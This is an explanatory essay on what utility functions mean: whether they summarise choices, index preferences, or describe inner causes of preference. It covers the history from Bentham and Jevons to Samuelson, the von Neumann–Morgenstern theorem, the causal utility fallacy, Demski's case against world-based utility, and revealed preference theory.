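# Utility functions: descriptions of preferences or causes of them?

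## What is a utility function, and in what ways can it be read?

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, decision theorists use them to work out what a rational person would do under risk, and moral philosophers have used the word "utility" in more than one sense when comparing better and worse outcomes. People who agree on all the mathematics still disagree about what the numbers stand for.

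If a person always chooses tea over coffee, an economist can write u(tea) > u(coffee). This inequality could be read in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. It might be shorthand for her choices, a measurement of an attitude she has, or a description of some quantity inside her that helped cause those choices.

### From a ranking to numbers

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to an agent, concern value, and compare one item with another. Preferring tea to coffee is therefore a preference, but merely liking tea is not, because it involves no comparison. Whether such a ranking is a state of mind or only a pattern in what a person does is disputed, and the definition is best kept neutral on that question.

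Economists use "choice" to mean the action of taking one of the available options. In everyday speech, the word can also mean the deliberation beforehand, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman removes this ambiguity in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Following the economist Kenneth Arrow, he also requires the description of an option to include everything that matters to the agent. Few people prefer tea to coffee regardless of the hour, the weather and what they are eating, so the description usually has to include such details.

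Two conditions on preferences matter most. The notation x ≽ y means that the agent prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

The agent is indifferent when x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold, and strictly prefers x when only x ≽ y does. Real people violate both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. A coffee drinker faced with a thousand cups, containing from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. Most economists know this and use the conditions anyway, some as an approximation of behaviour and some as a standard of rationality.

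The tea drinker might rank tea first, then coffee, then water. Hausman describes how to turn such a ranking into a utility function using lined paper. One writes better options on higher lines and ties on the same line. Every option has a place because the ranking is complete, and none needs more than one because it is transitive. One can then number the lines in any way that gives higher lines higher numbers.

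| Drink | One utility function | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 3 | 900 |
| Coffee | 2 | 5 |
| Water | 1 | 1 |

Both columns describe the same ranking, and only the order of the numbers carries information. The 900 does not mean that tea is 180 times as good as coffee, or that the step from coffee to tea is larger than the step from water to coffee. Economists therefore call this kind of utility ordinal. In mathematical terms, the function is unique up to a positive monotone transformation, which means that any renumbering that keeps the order describes the same preferences.

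A ranking can also exist without a utility function. With finitely many options the lined-paper method always works, but with a continuum of them it can fail. Hausman imagines a buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents preferences of this form when both features vary continuously. Each level of efficiency would need its own stretch of the number line, and the line can't contain uncountably many separate stretches. The buyer can still compare any two cars, so something other than a single real number attached to each car must guide her comparisons.

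When options involve risk, the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose the tea drinker can have either coffee for certain or a lottery with a 0.4 chance of tea and a 0.6 chance of water. If tea, coffee and water have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than coffee's 2. If they have utilities 900, 5 and 1, the lottery's expected utility is 360.6, which is more than coffee's 5. The two columns are therefore no longer interchangeable, and her choices among lotteries can help to show which one fits her. Given suitable axioms, only the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

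### Three readings

Choices, preferences and utilities are different things, though writers often conflate them. A tea drinker who takes coffee because the café has run out of tea still prefers tea. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Utility is a number that somebody assigns. Hausman warns against thinking that a person picks a banana over an apple because the banana contains more utility, as though utility were something like pleasure.

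On the choice-summary reading, a utility function only summarizes the choices an agent makes or would make. Writing u(tea) > u(coffee) records that she takes tea, or would take it, when both are on offer. Preferences also only summarize choices on this reading, and neither preferences nor utilities cause anything. Something causes her to choose tea, but people who use the function this way take no position on what it is.

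On the preference-summary reading, preferences are real states that, together with beliefs about what is on offer, cause choices, and the utility function is a numerical index of those states. The tea drinker's preference causes her choice, and the number 3 only represents that preference. Hausman defends this view of preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes a similar view in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where utility measures whatever motivates an agent, which may include bodily cravings, moral commitments and an image of the kind of person she wants to be. He would still model her motivation with one function even if it turned out that 23 distinct factors acted on it through a network of inhibition and reinforcement. So an accurate utility function need not correspond to any one thing inside the agent.

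On the causal reading, something in the agent plays the part of the utility function and produces her preferences and choices. A tea drinker, for example, would have some internal quantity that was higher for tea than for coffee, and she would prefer tea because that quantity was higher. The preference-summary reading, by contrast, allows an explanation of her choice to start with her preference.

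Textbook writers tend to reject this last view. Collins numbers three fruits 3, 2, 1 and then 300, 2, 1 to show that only the order matters, and adds that the mind doesn't work by calculating utilities. He may well be right, but the lined-paper construction isn't evidence either way, because it starts from a finished ranking and gives the same result whether that ranking came from stored numbers, habit or a rule such as "never coffee".

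Some positions do not fit neatly under one of these headings. In *Preferences*, the philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences are neither behaviour nor mental states, but dispositions that depend on belief. On his account, these dispositions can have quite different causes in, say, a committee and a single human being. This is closest to the preference-summary reading, except that what the numbers represent need not be psychological.

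### From a felt quantity to a ranking

The causal reading came first. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure determine what people do, and that "the chain of causes and effects" is fastened to their throne. By utility he meant the property of an object by which it tends to produce pleasure or prevent pain. In his terms, the tea has utility and the prospect of pleasure moves the drinker, but later writers soon used "utility" for both the property and the prospect of pleasure.

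The English economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, turned this psychology into a mathematical programme in the 1870s. He wrote that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". In his introductory chapter, reprinted in the Online Library of Liberty's *The Theory of Political Economy* (2020), he held that amounts of feeling continually prompt people to buy and sell, to labour and rest. He admitted that a unit of pleasure is difficult even to conceive, and he saw no way to compare one person's feelings with another's. He therefore proposed to estimate feelings from their effects, as physicists measure gravity by the motion of a pendulum. In his analogy, the will is the pendulum, and market price lists record its swings.

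The comparison is partly right, because a cause that nobody can observe directly may still be real. But gravity also causes tides and makes stones fall, so a physicist can check one effect against another. Jevons did not rely on choices alone, since he thought that intuition supplied the basic laws of economics. Yet he also quoted with approval the psychologist Alexander Bain's remark that it is an "identical proposition" that the greater of two pleasures sways the action, since the action alone determines which pleasure is greater. If Bain was right, explaining the tea drinker's choice by the greater pleasure of tea only repeats that she chose tea. Jevons partly saw this problem, noting that if we call every motive that attracts us "pleasure", it becomes impossible to deny that pleasure governs all action. Treating utility as a felt cause that observers can identify only by its effect already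 goes some way towards the choice-summary reading.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto attacked the theory at its weakest point, measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in the 1900s that social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons because nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring pleasure. The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* gives the example of a man who will laugh if asked how many units of happiness a banana would give him, but can say whether he would prefer a banana to an apple. Pareto's approach reversed the order of definition. Tea now had higher utility because the tea drinker preferred it, whereas before she had preferred it because it gave her more utility. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to remove cardinal utility, meaning utility with measurable magnitudes, from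 economics altogether. Their theory no longer treated utility as a feeling, but the people in it still acted on purpose and had preferences that were genuine mental evaluations.

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to do without that as well. He started from choice and showed that the standard analysis of consumer demand needs only the consistency condition that a buyer who selects one batch of goods over another does not at the same time select the other over the first. Ten years later he introduced the term "revealed preference" for this approach. Guala reports that several historians now doubt whether Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist, and most economists have not adopted the radical version of his idea.

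The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, made the sizes of the gaps between utilities meaningful again by deriving utilities from preferences among lotteries. They still treated preference as basic and constructed the numbers to fit it, rather than returning to utility as a feeling. Economists kept the word "utility" through all of these changes, which accounts for a good deal of the confusion. For Bentham, a cup of tea has utility because of what it does to the drinker, while for von Neumann and Morgenstern its utility depends on how she ranks gambles in which it is a prize.

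### Where the readings disagree

Suppose the tea drinker took tea on all two hundred mornings on record. Holders of all three readings can write u(tea) > u(coffee), which fits the whole record, but they disagree about choices that nobody has yet observed. Guala describes two men, Tony and Vincent, who go to the same pizzeria. Vincent goes because he prefers it, while Tony prefers another one that he believes is closed. Like Tony, the tea drinker might prefer coffee but think, wrongly, that the coffee machine is broken. If a colleague told her on day 201 that it worked, she would switch, and someone who knew only her past choices would have had no reason to expect it.

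A defender of the choice-summary reading can answer that the definition always covered possible choices, including those the agent would make if she were better informed. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than a preference, and that nobody can predict it without assumptions about what the agent believes. Whether revealed preference can survive that reply is a separate dispute.

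The causal reading also leads to predictions that the preference-summary reading does not. The tea drinker's two hundred mornings of tea could come from a single inner value for tea or from separate habits. If a single value causes all her choices, and a run of bad cups lowers it, her preference for tea should weaken against coffee, against water and as a lottery prize, all at about the same time. If her preferences come from separate habits, she might stop choosing tea over coffee at breakfast but still choose it over water as readily as before.

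The readings also differ over explanation. On the choice-summary reading, "She took the tea because it has the higher utility for her" explains nothing. On the preference-summary reading, it points to a cause, though not a very informative one without an account of what her preference depends on. Hausman concedes that if economists could say nothing about what determines preferences among the things people choose, every explanation of a choice would be that the agent preferred what she took. The explanation becomes informative when her preference depends on a belief, such as that coffee will keep her awake, because one can then predict what news would change the preference. The causal reading is riskier because it treats utility as a quantity in her that causes the choice, and there may be no such quantity.

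How we read a utility function also affects what it means to serve someone's preferences. In Hausman's account, normative economics aims to help people move up their preference rankings. A host who goes by the tea drinker's past choices brings her tea, while one who goes by her preferences and knows about her mistake tells her that the coffee machine is working. If some inner quantity produces her preferences, a well-meaning host could instead change that quantity so that she came to prefer whatever was in the cupboard, though few people would call that serving the preferences she had.

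Schwarz distinguishes utility as welfare from utility as what motivates a person, and notes that Bentham and John Stuart Mill did not properly separate the two. In one of Hausman's examples, parents who buy shoes for a seven-year-old are thinking about the child's good, not their own. Schwarz describes a person in an abusive relationship whose partner has manipulated her into wanting above all to please him. Her actions may accord with her utilities in the motivational sense and still be against her interest. Similarly, a utility function may describe exactly what motivates the tea drinker without settling whether so much tea is good for her.

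## Do the theorems of expected utility show that a utility function causes preferences?

The lined-paper construction starts from a finished ranking, so few people would think that its numbers caused the ranking. A causal reading is more tempting for gambles. Suppose $100 has utility 1 for an agent and $0 has utility 0. A ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads then has an expected utility of 0.5, and we can calculate this without asking her about the ticket. Hausman observes at the start of *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2006) that students new to the theory tend to read it as explaining preferences for lotteries by preferences for outcomes. The calculation looks like a causal explanation of why she wants the ticket, but whether it is one depends on where the utilities of the prizes come from.

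### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's ranking of lotteries with known probabilities. The lottery written pL + (1 − p)N yields L with probability p and N otherwise, where L and N may be sure prizes or further lotteries. Schwarz names five axioms in *Why MEU?*, his textbook chapter on the principle that rational agents maximise expected utility. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and the other three concern risk.

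- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N. The right mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Reduction: only the final probabilities matter. A 50% chance of winning a ticket that itself has a 50% chance of paying $100 is as good as a 25% chance of $100.

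The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a function u such that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Here EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) for a lottery L that yields prizes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

The utility function is unique up to transformations of the form u′ = au + b, where a > 0. Replacing u with u′ changes every expected utility EU to a·EU + b, which preserves the order of the lotteries. Once we choose a zero point and a unit, the agent's preferences determine every other value.

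A common argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent who violates them will make plainly bad choices. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with C, a trader can sell her B for a penny, then A for another penny, then C for a third, leaving her with C again but three pence poorer. Schwarz points out that this argument fails against an agent who foresees the later offers. She knows that she would swap A for C at the last step, so at the second step she is choosing between keeping B and ending up with C at a cost of three pence. She keeps B, having paid only a penny for something she prefers to C. Schwarz then gives a different sequence of offers in which even a foresighted agent with these preferences gives up A for A minus a penny.

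Arguments of this kind give reasons for having orderly preferences, but they don't show what produces the order. An agent with a scale of values stored in her head would be safe from the trader as long as her preferences satisfied the axioms, and so would an agent whose habits happened to produce preferences that did.

### Building the numbers

Now suppose someone offers the tea drinker money instead of drinks. She prefers more money to less, so we can fix the scale by setting u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0.

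To find u($50), an interviewer asks whether she would rather have $50 for certain or some chance of $100, and varies the chance. At 60% she takes the $50, at 80% she takes the gamble, and at 70% she doesn't mind which she gets. So u($50) must equal the expected utility of the gamble at 70%, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. On a scale from 32 to 42, u($50) would be 39, also seven tenths of the way up.

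Squaring the numbers, however, would misrepresent her preferences. It would leave $100 at 1 and $0 at 0 but lower $50 from 0.7 to 0.49, ranking $50 below the 70% gamble even though she is indifferent between them.

The interviewer can now make a prediction about a pair of tickets that nobody has mentioned to her. One ticket gives a 50% chance of $50 and the other a 40% chance of $100, and both pay nothing otherwise. Their expected utilities are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so she should prefer the second. The same conclusion follows without any utilities:

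1. She is indifferent between $50 and a 70% chance of $100. This was her answer in the interview.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between a 50% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of that 70% gamble.
3. By Reduction, a 50% chance of a 70% chance of $100 is as good as a 35% chance of $100.
4. She prefers a 40% chance of $100 to a 35% chance. The two lotteries differ only in a slice of probability of 5%, which yields $100 in one and nothing in the other, and she prefers $100 to nothing, so Independence settles the matter.
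5. By Transitivity, she prefers the 40% chance of $100 to the 50% chance of $50.

The number 0.7 is a probability in a gamble that she ranked. Multiplying it by 0.5 is a shortcut for steps 2 and 3, and comparing 0.35 with 0.40 is a shortcut for step 4. The utilities record preferences she already has, and we can use them to work out what else she must prefer if she obeys the axioms. She need not have gone through these steps or multiplied anything herself.

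### The causal utility fallacy

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the preferences come first, and the theorist gives the second ticket the higher expected utility because she prefers it. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa listed the reverse claim, that she prefers the ticket because its expected utility is higher, among the common fallacies about utility. The game theorist Ken Binmore later named it the "causal utility fallacy".

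They are clearly right about the example. The 0.35 is half of 0.7, and the 0.7 is the tea drinker's own answer to a question about gambles. Anyone who cites 0.35 as the cause of her preference between the tickets is citing another of her preferences and assuming that she is consistent. That may be useful to know about her, but it doesn't tell us what made her want either ticket.

This charge is limited, however, because Luce, Raiffa and Binmore are describing the order in which a theorist defines things, which can differ from the order in which things cause one another. Someone who builds a thermometer scale gives a day a high number because the mercury is high, but the mercury is high because the day is hot. Likewise, a theorist could assign utilities based on an agent's preferences, and those numbers could happen to track something in the agent that causes the preferences. Someone who believes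 in such a cause commits the fallacy only if they infer it from the theorem.

John Broome draws a related distinction in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993). He imagines a person whose taste for comfort (c) and excitement (e) depends on her age (t):

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Comfort gets more weight as she gets older. The variables before the semicolon are the objects of her preference, and the variable after it, her age, is the cause of it. Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Using natural logarithms, U is about 3.85 at age 40 and 3.93 at age 60. The function contains no information about whether she likes getting older, so this increase doesn't show that she does. Dividing U by t/100 gives another function, V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e, which represents the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age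 and the same influence of age on them, but V falls from about 9.63 to 6.55 over the same twenty years.

Broome shows that economists have made this mistake in less obvious cases. In 1978 Menahem Yaari modelled a drinker whose taste for whisky grows with the amount she has already drunk. In Broome's simplified version, her utility on the second day is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the whisky she drinks on the first and second days and b₂ is the bread she eats on the second day. More whisky on the first day raises this number, and Yaari took the increase to be good for her. But w₂ + b₂/w₁ represents her second-day preferences equally well, and more whisky on the first day lowers it. Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

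Broome doesn't object to causal explanations of preference, and his examples include two causes, age and past drinking. A utility function can describe how these causes affect what a person wants, but it doesn't follow that utility is itself a cause. U and V move in opposite directions as the person ages, which is a good reason to doubt that either number causes her preferences.

### What explains a preference for a gamble?

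Hausman (2011) argues that economists need to explain how preferences arise, because their predictions and explanations rely on theories of preference formation that need further development. In game theory, for example, a player's preference for a strategy depends on what she thinks the other players will do and on how she ranks the results. In *Game Theory and Consequentialism*, Hausman (2012) therefore calls game theory "unavoidably a theory of the formation of preferences among strategies". Similarly, a person wants a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of winning $100 because she wants the money and thinks that the ticket might bring it.

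All of this is compatible with the preference-summary reading. Her preferences among outcomes, together with her beliefs about probabilities, cause her preferences among gambles, and the utilities summarize both. But her ranking of outcomes and her beliefs about probabilities are not enough to explain her choices among gambles. Suppose the tea drinker has a brother who also prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to nothing, but who is indifferent between $50 and a 50% chance of $100. Both must choose between a 50% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $100. The expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.30 for her, and 0.25 and 0.30 for him, so she chooses the first gamble and he chooses the second. They rank the sure sums in the same way and believe the same probabilities, so something else must account for the difference.

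A realist about utility could say that the cause is how strongly each of them wants the money. Schwarz writes in *Why MEU?* that an act's utility measures how strongly the agent desires to perform it. If so, the interview about $50 measured strength of desire. The tea drinker wants the first $50 more than the second, while her brother wants both equally, and this is why they prefer different tickets. On this view, it is reasonable to say that a gamble attracts her because of the utilities of its prizes, as long as "utilities" means the strengths of her desires and not the numbers that represent them.

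A second difference between them would produce the same answers. She might want each dollar as much as the last but dislike uncertainty, while he doesn't mind it. Economists usually treat the declining value of extra money and the dislike of risk as one thing. If someone prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1000, economists assign utilities such as 0, 1 and 4 to £0, £100 and £1000, so that the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure sum has 1. Schwarz finds this strange, because someone who loves the thrill of gambling might value each extra pound less than the last, and someone who values every pound equally might still avoid risk. The shape of the utility function reflects both attitudes without separating them.

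Sometimes a liking for safety does make a detectable difference to the preferences. Schwarz describes a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws a ball from an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball.

| Lottery | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| B | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| C | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
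| D | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Many people prefer C to D, because C guarantees £1000, but prefer B to A, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utilities fit both preferences, because preferring C to D requires 0.2u(£1000) to be greater than 0.19u(£1200) + 0.01u(£0), and preferring B to A requires it to be smaller. The second pair differs from the first only in the prize for a red ball, which changes equally for both lotteries, so these people violate Independence.

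The theorem therefore doesn't give them a utility function over money. They may still want £1200 and want to avoid disappointment, each to a definite degree, and both desires may influence the choice. Schwarz suggests that the outcome of drawing blue under D is really "£0 and considerable frustration", and once the table includes the frustration, the conflict with expected utility can disappear. This leaves open how much redescription a theory can allow before any behaviour at all fits some utility function. But neither satisfying nor violating the axioms proves whether someone has strengths of desire.

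Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about welfare. The economist John Harsanyi used two theorems to justify utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that the theorems show at most that overall good is a sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and don't connect those utilities with well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" had a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to match.

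A realist about desire could likewise say that the everyday notion of "strength of desire" is vague and that gambles make it exact. This answers the complaint that the numbers might measure the wrong thing. But if preferences among lotteries determine what "how strongly she wants $50" means, then the strength of her desire can't also independently explain those preferences. To keep the explanation, the realist needs some other way to identify how strong a desire is.

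### One set of preferences, several calculations

Even if something inside the agent does score the tickets, we can't tell from her preferences what the score is. Imagine two machines that choose between tickets by scoring them. The first multiplies the square root of each prize in dollars by the prize's probability and adds up the results, which gives the sum of p√x. The second does the same and then squares the total, which leaves the ranking of the tickets unchanged.

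| Ticket | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $25 | 4 | $16 |
| 50% chance of $100 | 5 | $25 |
| $36 for certain | 6 | $36 |

Squaring never changes the order of positive numbers, so the machines rank every pair of tickets the same way. Both score $50 equally with a chance of about 71% of $100, which is close to the tea drinker's answer. But they calculate different things. The second machine's score is the amount of money that, received for certain, would be exactly as good as the ticket. This score is not an expected utility, because the machine scores $100 at 100 and $0 at 0, which average 50, but scores an even chance of the two at 25.

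The uniqueness part of the theorem doesn't exclude the second machine, even though squaring is not of the form au + b, because uniqueness holds only among functions that assign numbers to prizes and rank lotteries by the expected value of those numbers. Anyone who applies the theorem to the second machine's choices will get √x, up to a change of zero and unit, and will be right about every choice it makes. But the final score inside the machine is the square of the expected value of √x.

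Other theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, also derive the agent's degrees of belief from her preferences instead of taking the probabilities as given. This leaves more ways for agents with the same preferences to differ internally. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that preferences which fit an expected utility maximiser also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, provided that she combines them with her desires by a different rule. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give an example that replaces every probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. An impossible event then gets −1, an even chance gets 0 and a 90% chance gets 8. These numbers can be negative and have no upper limit, and they do not add up as probabilities must. But they keep events in the same order, and an agent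 who had them could make all the same choices by converting each number b back into the weight 1 − 1/(b + 2) whenever she had to choose.

According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda treats all such representations as different notations for one state of mind and holds that only what they share is real. An agent may really think rain more likely than snow, but "0.5 more likely" is part of the notation. If we say the same about utility, the two machines' scores are two ways of writing down one ranking of tickets. There is then no question of which score is the true one, and we must give up most of the idea that a utility function causes preferences.

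Meacham and Weisberg object that this throws away too much. A person hardly has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. She has to think a little harder about whether to stake it on Bush being an alien or on Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the gap between her degrees of belief would explain the difference in time, but a bare ordering of them would not. The objection is good, and it applies equally well to desires. However, it relies on how long a choice takes, which is not part of the preference ordering that the theorems start from.

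They mainly criticise the use of representation theorems to say what an agent's beliefs and utilities are. They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it is still a cash machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, a perfect maximiser of expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he prefers the course that keeps her safe and acts on that preference. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him his old utilities.

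A reader may doubt that such a mind is possible, since desires surely have some connection with preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this doubt relies on an assumption about psychology that the theorem doesn't supply. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, the evidence for it is poor. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2295 computer. Many will leave the room rather than brush away a cockroach they know is harmless. Psychologists have recorded systematic violations of the axioms, and Meacham and Weisberg hold that rival theories of choice, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's preferences better. One could count every impulse and habit as part of a person's utilities, but utility would then be only what is left of preference after removing belief.

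The other option is to make the assumption true by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Nobody can then refute the claim, but it is no longer about the desires that people ordinarily cite to explain what they do. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) agrees that the theorems leave a gap for belief, since they don't show that the probability function they construct must match the agent's degrees of belief. He tries to justify a version of decision theory that doesn't start from preferences in this way.

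None of this counts against the existence of inner desires that come in degrees. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions that serious work in psychology will have to sharpen, and that may or may not prove viable. They reject the idea that a proof about preferences can replace that work.

### Utilities without complete worlds

The theorems also do not show that an agent who maximises expected utility must contain a function that takes in a complete world and returns a number. Textbooks can suggest this because they usually define utility on outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about, and then calculate the values of acts from the values of outcomes. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls a strong form of this picture "reductive utility". In that form, the worlds are complete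 physical descriptions and the agent must be able to compute the function.

Demski thinks that this is the wrong place to begin. People care about friends and gardens, and did long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. There also seem to be preferences that no computable function on worlds can capture. Suppose an agent only wants somebody to press a certain button at some point. A world has utility 1 if this ever happens and 0 if it never does. If nobody has pressed the button after a million years, the utility could still be either 0 or 1, so a procedure that reads through the history of a world where nobody ever presses it can never determine the utility.

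His alternative is a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which probabilities and values both attach to events. An event here is anything that might be true, such as that it rains tomorrow or that the agent takes her umbrella. The values have to fit together according to Jeffrey's axiom. For an event A that may come about along with S or without it,

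U(A) = U(A and S) × P(S given A) + U(A and not S) × P(not S given A).

Suppose that taking an umbrella has value 6 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry, and that the chance of rain is 25%. Taking the umbrella must then have value 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 7.5. The agent could calculate the 7.5 from the 6 and the 8, but she could also start with the 7.5 and the 6 and calculate the 8. She could divide "it rains" further, into drizzle and downpour, or leave it whole. Her values don't all have to be derived from a bottom level of values for complete worlds.

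The button is now less of a problem. An agent who thinks that setting an alarm makes it 90% likely that somebody will eventually press the button can give "I set the alarm" a value of 0.9 without inspecting an endless history. Demski calls his case orthodox because it stays within the usual Bayesian theory of belief and value. We can still speak of a function on worlds that would justify the values of events, but the agent doesn't have to be able to compute it.

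The framework doesn't remove every problem of this kind. If somebody will press the button if a randomly chosen computer program halts, and won't if it runs forever, then no procedure can compute even the probability that the button gets pressed. It is also not obvious that the framework better describes how people think. Someone deciding whether to change jobs often seems to imagine the possible results, judge how good and how likely each would be, and form a view of the job from those judgments.

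Demski's argument removes one reason to expect to find a utility function on worlds inside an agent who behaves coherently, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find. The agent might store the values of events, and these might cause her choices. Or she might store no values and merely make choices that a theorist could describe with Jeffrey's axiom.

An engineer could build two different machines that choose between lottery tickets. The first stores a value for each sum of money, multiplies the values by the probabilities on each ticket, and takes the ticket with the larger total. If someone changed the value it stored for $50, its choices would shift among all the tickets with a $50 prize. It would be correct to say that this machine took a ticket because the ticket's expected utility was higher, and saying so would not commit Binmore's fallacy. The second machine, built for the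 same finite set of tickets, contains only a table listing the preferred ticket in every pair. If the engineer copied the table from the first machine's choices, the two machines would satisfy the axioms equally well, and any utility function that represented one would represent the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof applies to both, so we can't use it to determine which machine a person, or a brain, resembles.

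## Can preferences explain choices if they are read off from choices?

Many economists only want to predict what a customer will buy, so they are content not to know whether she resembles the machine that calculates or the one that looks up its answers in a table. On the choice-summary reading, her preferences are just the pattern in what she buys or would buy. This makes preferences easier to observe, but then it is hard to see how her preference for tea could explain why she bought it.

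### The weak axiom

Suppose a café customer spends £10 a week on drinks. Tea costs £1 and coffee £2 in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2.

| Purchase | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 teas, 4 coffees | £10 | £8 |
| B: 1 tea, 8 coffees | £17 | £10 |
| C: 4 teas, 2 coffees | £8 | £10 |

She buys A in week 1 and B in week 2. In week 2 she could have bought A for £8, so economists say she has revealed a preference for B over A. Her purchase of A in week 1 doesn't conflict with this, because B would have cost £17 that week.

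If she had bought C in week 2, her choices would conflict. She would have taken A when she could afford C, and then C when she could afford A. Samuelson's consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, excludes this. If a buyer takes x when she can afford a different purchase y, she must never take y when she can afford x. In symbols, if she buys x at prices p and y at prices q, then

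p·y ≤ p·x implies q·x > q·y,

where p·x is the cost of x at prices p.

When a shop sells three or more goods, a buyer can satisfy the weak axiom and still reveal preferences that run in a circle. Hendrik Houthakker excluded such circles with a stronger axiom in 1950. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, this showed that the revealed preference approach and ordinal utility theory have the same implications for demand. Sydney Afriat then showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. For the customer who bought A and then B, one such function is

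u = the smaller of (teas + 2 × coffees) and (2 × teas + coffees + 2).

Nothing she could afford in week 1 scores more than A's 10, and nothing she could afford in week 2 scores more than B's 12. If both drinks cost £1 in week 3, the function predicts that she will spend her £10 on 4 teas and 6 coffees. But if we replaced the second bracket with (teas + ½ × coffees + 6), the new function would fit both weeks equally well and predict 6 teas and 4 coffees. Economists usually narrow the possibilities by assuming a particular family of functions and estimating its parameters.

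The 1s and 2s in the first formula are the café's prices. The formula describes the customer's purchases perfectly, but she probably didn't have it in her head before she saw the price list.

### Definition and evidence

An economist might treat a customer's purchases as evidence of her preferences. Another might say that "she prefers B to A" means only that she takes B when she could have A. People use the name "revealed preference" for both views, but Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that an economist can accept the first without accepting the second. Palaeobiologists have only fossils and other geological findings to go on, but their theories are about how life evolved. An economist could likewise use only choices as evidence and still hold that they reveal a state of mind.

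Only the definition conflicts with the preference-summary reading, and its scope is narrow. As Beck points out, an economist who accepts the definition can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind, because she is only claiming that "preference" has a different, technical meaning in her economic models.

### The case for the definition

Samuelson wanted to free the theory of demand from utility, which nobody could measure. Anyone can check a list of prices and purchases. If preferences are patterns in that list, economists also don't have to infer what lies behind a customer's purchases, which they might get wrong.

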